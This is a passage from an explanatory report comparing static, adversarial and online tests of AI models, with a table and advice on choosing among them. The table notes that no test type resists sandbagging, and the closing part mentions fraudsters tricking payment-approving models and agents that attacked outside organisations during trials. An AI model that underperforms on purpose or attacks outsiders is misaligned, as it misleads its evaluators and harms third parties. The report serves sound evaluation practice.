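Ho and colleagues checked their original estimates against METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete and found close agreement. The current index includes METR's measure as one of its benchmarks, so agreement between the two is no longer independent evidence.

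### Which test suits which decision

| | Static | Adversarial | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Usually low for each additional model | High if people write and check the questions, lower if a model writes them | Low with existing contests, high for trials with thousands of users |
| Delay | Hours or days | Hours for an automated search, months for repeated rounds with people | Weeks for forecasts and most trials |
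| Repeatability | High if the settings also stay the same | High for a published set, low for a new search for failures | Low, because events happen once and users change |
| Resistance to memorised answers | Low for public questions, higher for private ones | High until the makers publish the questions | High if the material is newer than the model's training |
| Resistance to tuning | Low | Higher if testers keep looking for new weaknesses | Limited, because developers can practise the format or learn voters' tastes |
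| Resistance to cheating during the test | Depends on isolation and checking | Depends on isolation and checking | Depends on isolation and checking, though new tasks have fewer published answers |
| Resistance to dishonest votes | Not affected if a program marks the answers | Needs independent checkers | Low for small public rankings |
| Resistance to sandbagging | None | None | None |
| Main risk | People rely on an outdated or inflated score | People mistake selected failures for typical performance | The test harms users or outsiders |

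A static benchmark is the best choice for checking each new version during development, for repeating another researcher's result, and for following progress over many years. It is also enough to rule out a model that fails basic tasks, provided the tester has made a fair attempt to get the model's best performance.

Adversarial tests suit decisions that depend on the worst case. A bank that lets a model approve payments needs to know whether a fraudster can trick the model, even if it handles ordinary requests well. But as Bowman warned, the failures found in these tests won't show how often ordinary customers will encounter an error.

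If a buyer suspects that a model has memorised a public benchmark, a few hundred new tasks of the same kind are a better check than another old benchmark. To find out whether the model saves staff time, the buyer needs a randomised trial in their own workplace. Agents need strict limits on what they can access during such a trial, because some have attacked outside organisations during tests.

Most organisations can't afford to run every kind of test on every model. A company choosing among 20 models could use a static benchmark to discard the clearly weaker ones, then test the remaining three or four on recent tasks from its own work. If two finalists are only a couple of points apart on the benchmark, the company should choose between them based on price and their results on its own tasks.
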